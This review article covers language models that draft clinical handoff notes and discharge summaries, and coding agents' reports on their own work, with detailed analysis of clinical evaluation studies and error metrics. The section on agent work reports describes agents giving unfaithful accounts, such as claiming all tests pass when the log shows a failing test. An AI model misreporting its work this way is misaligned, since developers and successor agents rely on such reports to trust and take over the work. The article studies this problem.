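# Language models drafting handoff notes and summaries of unfinished work

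## What a handoff note has to carry and how a model writes one

A handoff note is a written account that lets someone else take over a patient or a task. Hospital staff often hand patients over by word of mouth, but they may also write a note when responsibility for a patient passes from the emergency department to a ward or from one shift to the next. When a patient leaves the hospital, the note is a discharge summary for the clinicians who continue the care. Large language models now draft such notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists several summarising tools already in hospitals, including one inside Epic's records software and Stanford's ChatEHR. Coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision, write similar accounts of their own work.

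In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department feverish and confused. The doctors suspect a urinary infection. They send blood for a culture, a test that grows any bacteria in the sample and takes a day or more. Then they give her fluid and a first dose of antibiotic and admit her. The ward doctor who takes over that evening needs to know how she is now, what treatment she has received and how she responded, which findings point to the urinary tract, and that the culture result will arrive during someone else's shift.

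*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) gives a similar example from coding. One agent, which the paper calls the predecessor, has changed the code that normalises an input value and stopped while one test still fails on an edge case. The agent that resumes the work, called the successor, needs the name of the changed file, the exact command that runs the failing test, the failure it produced, and the predecessor's remaining doubt about whether the change preserves existing behaviour.

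In both cases the note has to carry the present state, what the predecessor tried, the evidence, and anything still unresolved. A successor can recover part of the present state without a note, by examining the patient or reading the code, but this won't reveal a sample in a laboratory or a fix that someone tried and abandoned. *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* describes a child for whom a doctor ordered a urine culture the night before discharge. The discharging team did not know about the culture, which grew *E. coli*, and nobody followed it up. Several days later the child came back with sepsis and needed intensive care before recovering fully. About 40% of patients leave hospital with at least one test pending, and one systematic review found that between 20% and 61% of results went without follow-up after discharge.

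### The drafting steps

A system first collects the record on which the note will be based. In a hospital, that is the chart, which includes clinicians' notes, laboratory values, vital signs and orders. Roughly 80% of it is free text, according to *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*. The draft will lack any knowledge that nobody wrote down. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, found that physicians writing their own handoff notes often add such knowledge. When the record is transcribed from a conversation, speech recognition can also introduce errors, and a model that copies the transcript accurately will repeat them in the note. *For the record*, a review of voice documentation by O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), mentions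 a system that turned an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into ten minutes.

Next the system cuts the record to fit the model's input limit, which is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). This step can introduce errors of omission before the model has processed anything. Input limits also affect research. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) excluded every emergency note of 3,500 tokens or more so that GPT-3.5, the smaller of their two models, had room to answer. Their results therefore leave out the longest notes, which probably describe more complicated visits. Newer models accept far longer inputs, but the record of a long admission or a day of agent work can still exceed their limits.

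The model then has to select what to include. Lin and colleagues studied 5,000 hospital admissions whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission. They had a model compare each sentence with the hospital course, the narrative part of the discharge summary, that a clinician had written. The narratives directly stated 5.9% of the sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. A summary therefore has to leave out most of the chart, and a poor selection either omits something the recipient needed or buries it in detail. Some pipelines use a separate model to rank sentences for selection. A general-purpose model with a single prompt selects and writes in one pass, and leaves no list of what it omitted.

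A model can introduce false statements when it writes the prose. Williams and colleagues found a GPT-4 summary that reported a positive result on a bedside examination for dizziness when the result was negative, and another that listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology that the original note never mentioned. In two summaries, the model presented the interim plan from a shift change as the final plan, an error that matters especially in a handoff. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial products that draft notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they report that two of the products documented physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

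Some systems fill fixed fields by rule and leave the rest to the model. In KC and Budathoki's coding notes, a script copies the changed files, the latest test command and its outcome from the logs, and the model adds its understanding of the problem, the work completed, the remaining uncertainty and a recommended next action. Filling fields by rule avoids invented laboratory values and file names, but it passes on wrong or outdated entries unchanged and has no field for a clue that the designers did not foresee. Hospitals also have structured formats for people to fill in, such as I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by the receiver.

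### An agent reporting on its own work

A model that drafts a ward note took no part in the treatment. Many people wrote the chart, which outlasts the note, and the ward doctor can open it. An agent's work report, by contrast, describes the agent's own work. It covers what the agent has done and found at one point in a task, and what state the work is in. The record behind it is the trajectory, a log of the agent's messages, commands, edits and tool results, which few recipients read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, note that developers often accept the work after reading only the report, and that an agent resuming the task later may have nothing else to go on.

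The agent may not have the whole log in view either. When its history nears the input limit, the usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the summary replaces it. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as routine in long tasks, with systems triggering it well before the input is full. The summarising model keeps what it judges important at that moment, and *Beyond Compaction* (2026) warns that this may not match what the agent needs later. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that a second compaction works on the output of the first, so each round can only discard more. An agent that reports at the end of a long task may therefore have only a summary of a summary of its early steps. *You don't need long context* (2026) argues that the full history need not be in the input, since an agent can search it selectively when a question comes up. A successor could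 do the same if someone keeps the log and passes it on.

### Kinds of error

An omission is something in the record that the recipient needed but the note leaves out. An inaccuracy misreports something in the record. A hallucination, which some clinical papers call a "confabulation" or "fabrication", has no basis in the record. Williams and colleagues class an error as an inaccuracy rather than a hallucination if the correct value appears somewhere in the original text. In their examples, the misreported dizziness examination is an inaccuracy, and the rheumatology visit that was never arranged is a hallucination.

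Other studies define fabrication differently. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) count content as fabricated if they cannot trace it to the input or if the input contradicts it. Their example is a physical finding that conflicts with the patient's actual examination. Under this definition, the dizziness error would change category. Hallucination rates from different clinical papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the raters were equally careful.

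For agents, the corresponding term is the unfaithful claim, a statement in a work report that the record contradicts or does not support. If the agent with the failing test reports that all tests pass, its log contradicts the claim. If it reports that the change is safe for the rest of the program but never ran the other tests, the claim may be true, but nothing in the log supports it. Yang and colleagues count both as unfaithful, and they add that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately. The definition does not cover omissions, so an agent that accurately describes its edit but leaves out the failing test has made no unfaithful claim, even though its report serves its successor badly.

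This gap matters because the clinical evidence suggests that omissions are more common than false claims. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 model-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. Studies of agents mostly count false claims, so a low error rate in one of these studies doesn't show that the reports were complete.

### Two measures

Researchers usually break a note into claims, single statements that a reader can check, and compute two shares:

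precision = claims in the note that the record supports ÷ all claims in the note

recall = needed items that the note carries ÷ all needed items in the record

A record supports a claim if the claim follows from it, even if the wording differs. For example, in *FactEHR* (2024), the sentence "Left pleural effusion increased from prior scan" supports the claim that there is a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on the left side. Each inaccuracy or hallucination lowers precision, and each omission lowers recall. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that investigate patient records, is unusual among agent evaluations because it scores both, which it calls citation precision and evidence coverage.

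A note can have perfect precision and low recall, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chart of the feverish patient holds ten items that the ward doctor needs: the suspected source of infection, her present blood pressure, the antibiotic and its time, a normal head scan, a penicillin allergy, the volume of fluid given, a recent fall in kidney function, a pending blood culture, a pending urine culture, and the fact that nobody has yet asked her family whether she was confused before this illness. A model writes a note with twelve claims, all of which match the chart. Four of them cover the first four items. The other eight give her age, her arrival time, a clear chest X-ray and other true details that the ward doctor doesn't need. The note's precision is 12/12, or 100%, but its recall is 4/10, or 40%, and the six missing items include the allergy and both cultures.

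A note that gave only her age would also reach 100% precision. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) trains models on the F1 score, which combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). This helps only partly, because the invented note's F1 score of 0.57 doesn't show whether precision or recall was low. Plain recall also gives every item equal weight, so a note that dropped only the blood culture would score 90%.

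Measuring recall requires a list of what the note should have contained. *DocLens* (2023), which introduced claim recall for medical text, takes the list from a note that a clinician wrote for the same case. Fox and colleagues, who work at an AI evaluation company, checked 98 such reference notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. They build their list from the transcript instead, which they concede is a stricter standard than ordinary clinical writing. Reference notes can also include things a therapist learned by watching and handling the patient, which the transcript doesn't contain. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) therefore reports recall separately for claims that the transcript supports and for those that go beyond it, because the model is at fault only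 for missing claims the transcript supports.

Automated checking is also weaker for omissions. A checker can look for evidence for each claim in a note, but an omission leaves no text to check. Fox and colleagues gave language models pairs of notes, one intact and one with a single planted error, and recorded how often the flawed note got the lower score. Guessing would give a rate of 0.5. Across eight designs, the rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, and between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Listing the facts first and then looking for each one helped, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. It is less clear whether people share this weakness. O'Kane and colleagues think clinicians find omissions especially hard to spot in a draft because they have to notice that something is missing, but Fox and colleagues cite an experiment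 in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

### How raters score notes

Much of the clinical evidence consists of clinicians' ratings. In a blinded review, the raters do not know whether a person or a model wrote each note. A Likert scale is a short ordered scale, usually from 1 to 5, for rating a quality such as completeness or correctness. Inter-rater agreement is how closely independent raters' scores match. It is often reported as a kappa or an intraclass correlation, where 1 means complete agreement and a value near 0 means little or none beyond chance.

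Agreement on how much a detail matters can vary widely. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details, their agreement (kappa) was 0.177. A different pair of models, using a written rubric, reached 0.662. Lin and colleagues asked two clinicians the narrower question of whether a summary covered a given sentence from the chart, and their kappa was 0.647.

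Raters can agree closely on scores that don't reflect what a successor needs. Zhu and colleagues had three blinded emergency physicians rate ward-round records for 256 poisoning patients, some written by physicians and some by two late-2025 models, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The raters agreed well (intraclass correlation 0.839), and DeepSeek's records scored slightly higher in total than the physicians' (24.14 against 23.86 out of 25). But DeepSeek's records left out more than twice as many relevant facts (1.62 per record against 0.68), while fabrications hardly differed. DeepSeek's lead came from differential diagnosis and prognosis, and none of the five scores specifically measured completeness.

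## Emergency department handoff notes scored against physicians' notes

Many emergency departments hand over admitted patients by word of mouth, which leaves no physicians' notes to compare with a model's. But in April 2023, the New York teaching hospital that Hartman and colleagues studied introduced a compulsory written note, in a fixed template, for patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Informal checks three and six months later found that the notes varied in completeness, quality and usefulness. The researchers took the records of 1,600 patients admitted between April and September 2023, trained a system to fill in the same template, and had three emergency physicians score its notes and the original ones.

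### How the system wrote its notes

Fixed rules filled in five parts of the template: laboratory tests, vital signs, medications, orders for specialist consultations, and the radiologists' conclusions. The rules included some laboratory results, such as troponin, whenever they existed, but included others, such as lipase, only if they were abnormal. If a note had no lipase result, a ward doctor might not be able to tell whether the result was normal or nobody had ordered the test. A language model wrote the other five parts: the history of the present illness, the possible diagnoses, the immediate care plan, events in the department, and where the patient was going next.

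The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote the notes. It could take in only 4,096 tokens, so the system first shortened the record. It ranked the record's notes by type, with the emergency clinicians' own notes at the top, factored in when they were written, and removed duplicate sentences. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model that scores text instead of writing it, then estimated how likely each sentence was to contribute to a handoff note. Llama 2 received only the sentences selected this way. A detail could be lost because no rule covered it, because RoBERTa ranked it low, or because Llama 2 left it out. The physicians scored finished notes, so their ratings don't show which step lost a detail.

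Both models are long superseded. The hospital required patient data to stay on its own machines, which had 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, and Llama 2 was the best open model the team could run there. A current model could read the full record of most emergency visits and would probably do better than the ratings suggest.

The researchers trained the system on 1,500 of the encounters and held back the other 100 for testing. The physicians' own handoff notes were too uneven in quality to serve as examples of what the model should write, so Vince Hartman, the first author, spent 200 hours with three senior emergency physicians correcting and annotating them, or about seven and a half minutes per encounter. They also removed every mention of race. The researchers used notes from this edited set both to train the model and as the standard for the automatic scores.

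### The ratings

The reviewers read the emergency department records of 50 patients, chosen at random from the 100 test cases, and scored both notes for each patient from 1 to 5. They rated usefulness on the assumption that a physician would edit the note before signing it. Song, Park and colleagues (2025) tested that workflow on discharge notes in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*. The reviewers rated safety on the assumption that the note would replace the physician's note with nobody checking it. A safety score of 5 meant no identified risk, and 1 meant a risk to life.

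| Mean score out of 5 | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Curation | 4.24 | 4.76 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Overall patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The physicians' notes did better on every criterion. The gap was widest for readability and narrowest for completeness, but the published completeness figures are inconsistent. Hartman and colleagues also reported how many of the 150 completeness ratings (three for each note) fell at each score. Those counts give averages of 3.89 for the model and 4.21 for the physicians, a gap twice as large as the one between the published means. Hartman and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, which may come from how they combined the three reviewers' scores.

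The two sets of notes differ more clearly in their safety scores. In 13 of 150 ratings (8.7%), a reviewer judged that omissions from the model's note could lead to a level 2 safety event, the second most serious grade. Faulty logic received the same grade in 11 ratings (7.3%). No physician's note received a level 2 rating for either fault, although one received a single level 2 rating for overall risk. These percentages are shares of ratings rather than notes. The 13 ratings for omissions could have come from as few as five notes or as many as 13, which is 10% to 26% of the model's notes.

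Physicians also left things out. Reviewers rated the physicians' notes 3 or less for completeness 34 times, compared with 43 times for the model's notes, but never judged that a physician's omission posed a level 2 risk. Someone who has treated the patient probably knows better which details the ward can do without. A system that selects sentences by their resemblance to earlier handoff notes can omit an unusual but important finding as easily as a trivial one.

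Hallucinations were few, and only five ratings recorded any risk from one, all at the mildest grade. This fits the wider clinical evidence, in which omissions outnumber hallucinations. No rating of any kind reached level 1, the life-threatening grade, but with only 50 notes, that result is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

The article also gives a rate of "incorrectness", 9.6% for the model and 2.0% for the physicians, but its main text doesn't define the term. Both figures equal 5 minus the mean correctness score, divided by 5: (5 − 4.52) ÷ 5 is 9.6%, and (5 − 4.90) ÷ 5 is 2.0%. They are probably the correctness scores in another form rather than the share of statements or notes that were wrong, so they add no separate evidence about how often the notes misreported the record.

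### Why the automatic scores pointed the other way

Researchers often evaluate summaries with software because clinicians' time is expensive. In this study, the model's notes scored better than the physicians' on every automatic measure. The best known of these measures, ROUGE, counts the word sequences that a text shares with a reference text. On ROUGE-2, which counts two-word sequences, the model's notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' scored 0.088.

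A score based on shared two-word sequences can differ from a clinician's judgement. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference note contains the phrase "two blood cultures sent and pending". A physician writes "BCx x2 pending", which means the same thing to a colleague but scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference. Another note has "two blood cultures sent and negative", which shares four of the five sequences and scores 0.8, although it would lead the ward doctor to stop waiting for a result that could change the treatment.

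The choice of reference texts biased the comparison further towards the model. The references were the edited notes for the test encounters, and the model had been trained on 1,500 notes that the same people had edited in the same way, so it had learned their phrasing and level of detail. The physicians had written their notes for a ward team, before any of this editing. Their ROUGE-2 score was only 0.088, even though the edited notes started out as physicians' notes, which suggests that the editors replaced most of the original wording. ROUGE-2 therefore largely measured how closely each note matched the editors' style. BERTScore, which compares words by similarity of meaning, used the same references and also favoured the model.

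A third measure, SCALE, avoids this problem because it doesn't use the edited notes. It uses a language model to estimate whether the source notes support the summary's statements. The model's notes still scored higher, at 0.691 against 0.456 for the physicians' notes. Hartman and colleagues attribute the automatic results to the greater detail in the model's text and to the abbreviations and shortcuts in the physicians' notes. Physicians also add knowledge that isn't in the source notes, which lowers their SCALE score, although a ward doctor might find it the most valuable part of the note. The reviewers, who could understand the jargon, gave the physicians' notes 4.90 for correctness.

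A hospital that relied on the automatic scores would have concluded that the system wrote better notes than its physicians. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, though they also have weaknesses.

### The reviewers' part in the system

All three reviewers co-wrote the study. They had designed the rules for the fixed fields and helped edit the training notes, so the model was learning to write the kind of note they preferred. Hartman is affiliated with Abstractive Health, a company in New York, and a news report by Freeman identifies him as its chief executive and co-founder. *Automating and Evaluating LLM-Generated ED Handoff Notes*, a conference abstract on the project by Hartman, Campion and Zhang, gives the same affiliation for the second author, Xinyuan Zhang.

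The article's main text doesn't mention blinding. Even with names removed, the physicians' shorthand would often have revealed which notes were theirs. Reviewers who know which note is the machine's may mark it down for sounding unfamiliar, which could partly explain the large gap in readability. The three reviewers agreed fairly well (intraclass correlations of 0.70 to 0.79, except 0.59 for readability), but they had worked on the project together and practised the scoring on ten cases, so they may have shared preferences.

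People who build a system usually have reason to rate it generously, so these reviewers' decision to rank it below their colleagues' notes is more believable than the opposite ranking would have been. Their view that the errors were mostly mild deserves less confidence, because deciding whether a missing detail is a mild or serious risk takes judgement, and nobody outside the project checked their ratings. All three reviewers also work in emergency medicine, on the sending side of the handoff. A ward doctor, who has to act on the note without having met the patient, might have graded the omissions differently.

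### A blinded study with the opposite result

In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) took much more care with blinding, and the model did better than the physicians. (An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Physician- versus Large Language Model-Generated Clinical Summaries in the Emergency Department*.) They studied the "one-liner", the opening sentence of an emergency physician's note, which gives the patient's age, relevant medical history and reason for coming. Twenty-one emergency physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the model's one-liner with the treating physician's for 99 visits. The two appeared side by side in random order. The researchers also gave the model a guide to medical abbreviations, partly because inconsistent abbreviations might have revealed which sentence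 it wrote.

The reviewers gave the model 4.18 for accuracy and the physicians 3.40. For completeness the scores were 3.69 and 3.25, and for clinical usefulness 3.88 and 3.21. The result was much closer when the reviewers chose which sentence they preferred. They picked the model's in 50 cases and the physician's in 38, with 11 ties. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's 56.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 46.4% to 66.7%, which includes an even split.

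The system and the task both differ from those in the New York study. GPT-4o is far more capable than Llama 2, and the researchers did not train it further. They first had it choose, by title, which notes from the patient's last hospital admission were relevant to the present complaint. It chose a little over half of the available notes. They then gave it three one-liners that physicians had written for similar patients as examples. Without those examples, the model often confused past and present, describing a long-standing condition as a new complaint or assigning an old test result to the current visit. The examples reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

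A one-liner also has to cover less than a handoff note. It comes at the start of a visit and has no room for the treatment given, the patient's response or the tests still pending. A model could write excellent one-liners and still omit the feverish patient's pending blood culture from her handoff note.

The accuracy result depends heavily on what the reviewers could check. They received the patient's age, sex and presenting complaint, plus the notes from the earlier admission that the researchers had given the model. The treating physician had also spoken to the patient and examined them. Anything the physician learned that way would look unsupported to the reviewers, who had all the material behind the model's sentence. Golchini and colleagues acknowledge this imbalance and call the measured differences likely upper bounds on the model's real advantage, even after excluding 12 of the 111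 completed reviews because the physician's sentence gave a different complaint from the one supplied to the model.

The two studies' scores for physicians suggest that the imbalance was substantial. Emergency physicians scored 4.90 for correctness in New York, where reviewers had the record of the visit itself, and 3.40 for accuracy in San Francisco, where reviewers did not. The scores are not directly comparable because the reviewers and scoring instructions were different. Still, the San Francisco physicians are unlikely to have been so much less accurate than those in New York, and much of the gap probably comes from the material reviewers used to judge them.

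The reviewers' comments help explain why their preferences were closer than their ratings. One reviewer chose the physician's sentence because it mentioned unstable vital signs, which would have prompted the reviewer to see the patient sooner. Others liked the physicians' sentences for a detail that changed the likely diagnosis or indicated which specialist to call. Reviewers who preferred the model's sentences praised their dates and their fidelity to the chart, and one complained that a physician's sentence missed an important history of abnormal heart rhythm. In one pair, both sentences reported a clot in a brain vein that doctors had first suspected but the final scan did not appear to show, so choosing either sentence would not have corrected the diagnosis.

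Each visit had only one reviewer, and some reviewers were much stricter than others. The statistical analysis allowed for this, but the researchers warn that the completeness result, the smallest of the three, is the most vulnerable to these differences. The San Francisco study's better blinding makes it stronger evidence on how a model's prose compares with a physician's. The New York study remains more informative about whether it is safe to take over a patient's care from a model's note, because its notes had to include the care plan and its reviewers rated how dangerous the omissions were.

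### Notes from working shifts

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff* (2025) describes a study in which emergency clinicians rated GPT-4's handoff summaries during their shifts. Between February and April 2024, GPT-4 wrote summaries in the I-PASS format for 50 patients whom a New York University hospital's emergency department was handing over to inpatient teams. The median scores for quality and usefulness were both 4 out of 5. The clinicians raised safety concerns in three cases (6%), but with so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

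Clinicians on shift can notice things that a later reader of the chart would miss. Six comments concerned missing medications, laboratory results or other essential details. In eight, the clinician disagreed with how the model had described the patient's stability, vital signs or tests. I-PASS begins with the severity of the illness, but a chart may not record how sick the patient looks at the bedside. The study's abstract reports no comparison with physicians' own notes, so it's unclear from the score of 4 whether the summaries were better or worse than the usual handoff. The researchers recommend that future studies ask the recipients.

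The largest use has been in nursing handovers. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three hospitals in Taiwan where Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro began drafting nurses' end-of-shift notes. The software sends the model a separate instruction for each section. The note includes vital signs from the past eight hours, laboratory results from the past 48 hours, cultures from the past six days with pending ones marked, and a section for upcoming scans and examinations. This gives open items a fixed place in the note, which the New York template did only in part through its care plan and consultation orders. The time limits also exclude older results, even relevant ones.

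Between October and December 2024 the system drafted about 327,000 handover notes. Before its introduction, nurses needed an average of 3.45 to 4.32 minutes per patient, depending on hospital and shift. Afterwards they needed 1.17 to 2.54 minutes. The baseline covers a single month, the study had no control group, and the researchers excluded notes that took more than 20 minutes. Still, a drop this large across three hospitals is unlikely to be due to chance.

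Accuracy is much harder to judge from these logs. Nurses changed about 73% of the drafts before confirming them, with a range of 51% to 86% depending on the hospital, shift and month. The overall figure is approximate because one hospital's counts of changed drafts are identical for October and November in all three shifts, which looks like a copying error. Chen and colleagues did not classify the changes, so correcting a false blood pressure counts the same as rewording a sentence or adding a family's question. An unchanged draft may have been right, or the nurse may not have read it carefully. It is also unclear from the recorded times how long nurses spent checking. The drafting time is almost exactly 13% of the total in every hospital, shift and month, which suggests that someone calculated the split instead of measuring it.

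Chen and colleagues reported in the preprint's abstract that the model handled abnormal radiology and examination findings reliably but occasionally hallucinated when processing vital signs. The New York system avoided that risk by copying vital signs into the note using a rule-based method.

Other work on nursing handoffs provides less evidence. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool* reports on a pilot in five American hospitals. Nurses at one of them rated the tool as 86% accurate, but the figure comes from a company account and isn't defined, so it could refer to notes, statements or an average opinion. Vald, Sermet and colleagues (2025), in *AI-powered nursing handoffs*, had nurses rate the parts of a report template. The patient profile and the sections on actions and safety scored highly, which indicates what nurses want in a note more than how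 accurately a model fills it in. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* tests whether models can sort the contents of an invented spoken handover into categories, but doesn't have them write a handover. The closest study in intensive care, *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, concerns feedback to staff on their spoken handovers of surgical patients.

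*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) observes that studies in this area generally summarise a single stream of records or measure a draft against clinicians' judgement. The *structured handoff using intelligent framework for transitions trial*, at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, has a stronger design for testing the effect of such drafts in practice. It randomly assigns hospital physicians finishing a rotation to either their usual handoff software or the same software with a button that drafts the note from recent chart entries. Physicians with the button must review and edit the draft before sharing it with the colleague taking over.

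## Discharge summaries compared with those physicians wrote

Physicians routinely write a summary when a patient leaves hospital, so researchers can have a model summarise the notes from past admissions and ask clinicians to compare the two versions. In two blinded comparisons, one American and one Dutch, the model's summaries received about the same overall marks as the physicians' but left out more.

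### One hundred admissions in San Francisco

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, randomly selected 100 admissions of three to six days to the general medical service of the University of California, San Francisco, between 2019 and 2022. GPT-4 Turbo received the notes from each admission, except those about the discharge itself, and wrote the narrative part of the summary. Twenty-two attending (fully qualified) physicians then judged this version and the same part of the physician's summary in a blinded review.

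Fourteen of the reviewers were hospitalists, who look after inpatients and write discharge summaries. For each admission, two hospitalists read the notes and listed the errors in both versions. A third person merged their lists so that an error both had found counted once. The other eight were three primary care physicians and five physicians from skilled nursing facilities, who receive discharge summaries and act on them. Two of these recipients and the two hospitalists rated the quality of each pair of summaries. Hartman and colleagues had no recipients among their reviewers.

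The model's narratives scored 3.67 out of 5 for overall quality and the physicians' scored 3.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reviewers had no clear preference. They found the model's text more concise (4.01 against 3.70) and slightly more coherent (4.16 against 4.01), but less comprehensive (3.72 against 4.13). The nursing facility physicians especially liked its brevity, rating it 4.18 for concision against 3.62, but they agreed with the hospitalists and primary care physicians that it covered less.

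| Mean per summary, except where stated | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of each error (0 to 7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The model's summaries averaged 1.09 more errors than the physicians', and omissions accounted for 0.89 of those 1.09 errors. The model's summaries also contained more inaccuracies. Hallucinations were rare in both sets of summaries, and the physicians' slightly higher count could be due to chance.

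As in the study of one-liners, some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may have been true, because the reviewers could check them only against notes written before the discharge. The physicians' real error count may therefore be somewhat lower than 1.82, which would widen the gap. The reviewers may also have guessed the source of some summaries, because the physicians used more abbreviations and their text had more blanks where software had removed identifying details.

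The sample favours simple cases. Besides limiting the length of stay, the researchers excluded patients who had moved between specialties and admissions whose notes exceeded 31,000 tokens. They set the token limit for an earlier version of GPT-4, although the version they used could read four times as much. A three-week admission under several teams gives a model more to leave out, and this study can't show how many more errors the model would make.

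### Harm per error and harm per summary

Reviewers scored potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). A score of 1 meant distress or inconvenience, 2 meant that the patient might need additional treatment, and 4 meant possible permanent harm. The model's errors averaged 1.35, and the physicians' errors averaged 1.34.

The summaries may still have differed in safety, because an average per error ignores how many errors each summary contains. In an invented example, the feverish patient recovers and goes home. One summary omits that she needs a repeat kidney test, which a reviewer scores 2. Another omits the kidney test and also the date she should stop her antibiotic, a second error that scores 2. Both summaries average 2 per error, but the second could lead her family doctor to make two mistakes instead of one. The average can even fall as a summary gets worse. If the first summary also gave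 the wrong hour of admission, which scores 0, its average would drop from 2 to 1.

Multiplying the number of errors by their average harm gives a rough total of 3.9 points for the model's summaries (2.91 × 1.35) and 2.4 for the physicians' (1.82 × 1.34), so the model's total is about 60% higher. The relative difference was larger in the reviewers' own scores for whole summaries, which were 0.84 for the model's and 0.36 for the physicians'. These scores are not sums, and both are lower than the score of a single average error, probably in part because some reviewers found nothing wrong with a summary and gave it 0.

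Both whole-summary averages are below 1, the level of inconvenience, and the two versions differed mostly in mild errors. Across all 100 admissions, six of the model's errors and five of the physicians' scored 4 or more. Only one whole summary, written by the model, reached 4. There were too few serious errors to show whether the model makes them more often than physicians do. Ten of the eleven serious errors were omissions, so a tool that checked only for false statements would have caught at most one.

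### Errors in emergency summaries, by section

The same university's study of emergency visits used the same three error types and harm scale. Williams and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 summarise 100 visits by patients who were not admitted, using a single emergency physician's note for each visit. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the note it was based on. They had no physician-written summaries to assess, so the error rates don't show whether a physician would have done better.

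| Share of summaries | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one inaccuracy | 36% | 10% |
| At least one hallucination | 64% | 42% |
| At least one omission | 50% | 47% |
| No error of any kind | 10% | 33% |

GPT-4 introduced far fewer inaccuracies than the older model but omitted relevant information almost as often. Its summaries were also much shorter, with a median of 235 words compared with about 370 for the older model, from notes of about 800 words.

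The hallucination rate was 42%, compared with 0.23 per summary in the discharge study, but 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations came from the way the researchers prepared the notes. The software that removed identifying details sometimes removed clinical words too, and GPT-4 filled the gaps with guesses. One of these guesses was its most dangerous error, scored 6, in which it replaced a missing diagnosis with vertigo probably caused by a stroke, when the patient had a migraine. A hospital using the model on its own intact notes would not create these gaps.

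Another 27 hallucinations concerned what should happen after the visit. GPT-4 listed specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged (11 cases), warning signs that should prompt the patient to return (7), and instructions about medication or further care. Much of this was sensible advice for the diagnosis, but the reviewers counted it as hallucination because the note didn't contain it. When the researchers excluded the filled gaps and the invented follow-up instructions and warnings, the share of GPT-4 summaries without errors rose from 33% to 47%. An invented appointment is still a serious fault in a handoff, because a family doctor who reads that rheumatology will see the patient may not make the referral.

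GPT-4 most often omitted findings from the physical examination (20% of summaries) and from the history of the present complaint (10%). Its hallucinations and its few inaccuracies were most common in the plan. One senior physician scored the harm of each GPT-4 error, and the average scores were 0.70 for inaccuracies, 0.67 for omissions and 0.42 for hallucinations.

### A Dutch comparison without the chart

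*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested the GPT-4o-based drafting tool in Epic's records software at the university hospital in Groningen. Of 1,065 patients who left the hospital in one week of April 2025, 300 had a finalised letter from a physician. The researchers compared 292 of these letters, from 16 departments, with the tool's unedited summaries. Two of eight blinded clinicians rated each pair.

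| | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Median completeness (out of 5) | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Median correctness (out of 5) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Median conciseness (out of 5) | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Median total (out of 15) | 14 | 14 |
| Both reviewers would trust it in routine use | 85.3% | 95.5% |

The totals are equal because the model's higher scores for conciseness offset its lower scores for completeness. Completeness matters more in a handoff, because a recipient can skim a long summary but can't recover a fact that the summary leaves out.

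Most scores were close to the maximum, which left little room for differences. The two versions differed more clearly on the question about trust. For 43 of the model's summaries and 13 of the physicians', at least one reviewer did not trust the summary. For nine of the model's and none of the physicians', neither reviewer did. Mehri and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may have recognised the model's style and trusted it less for that reason.

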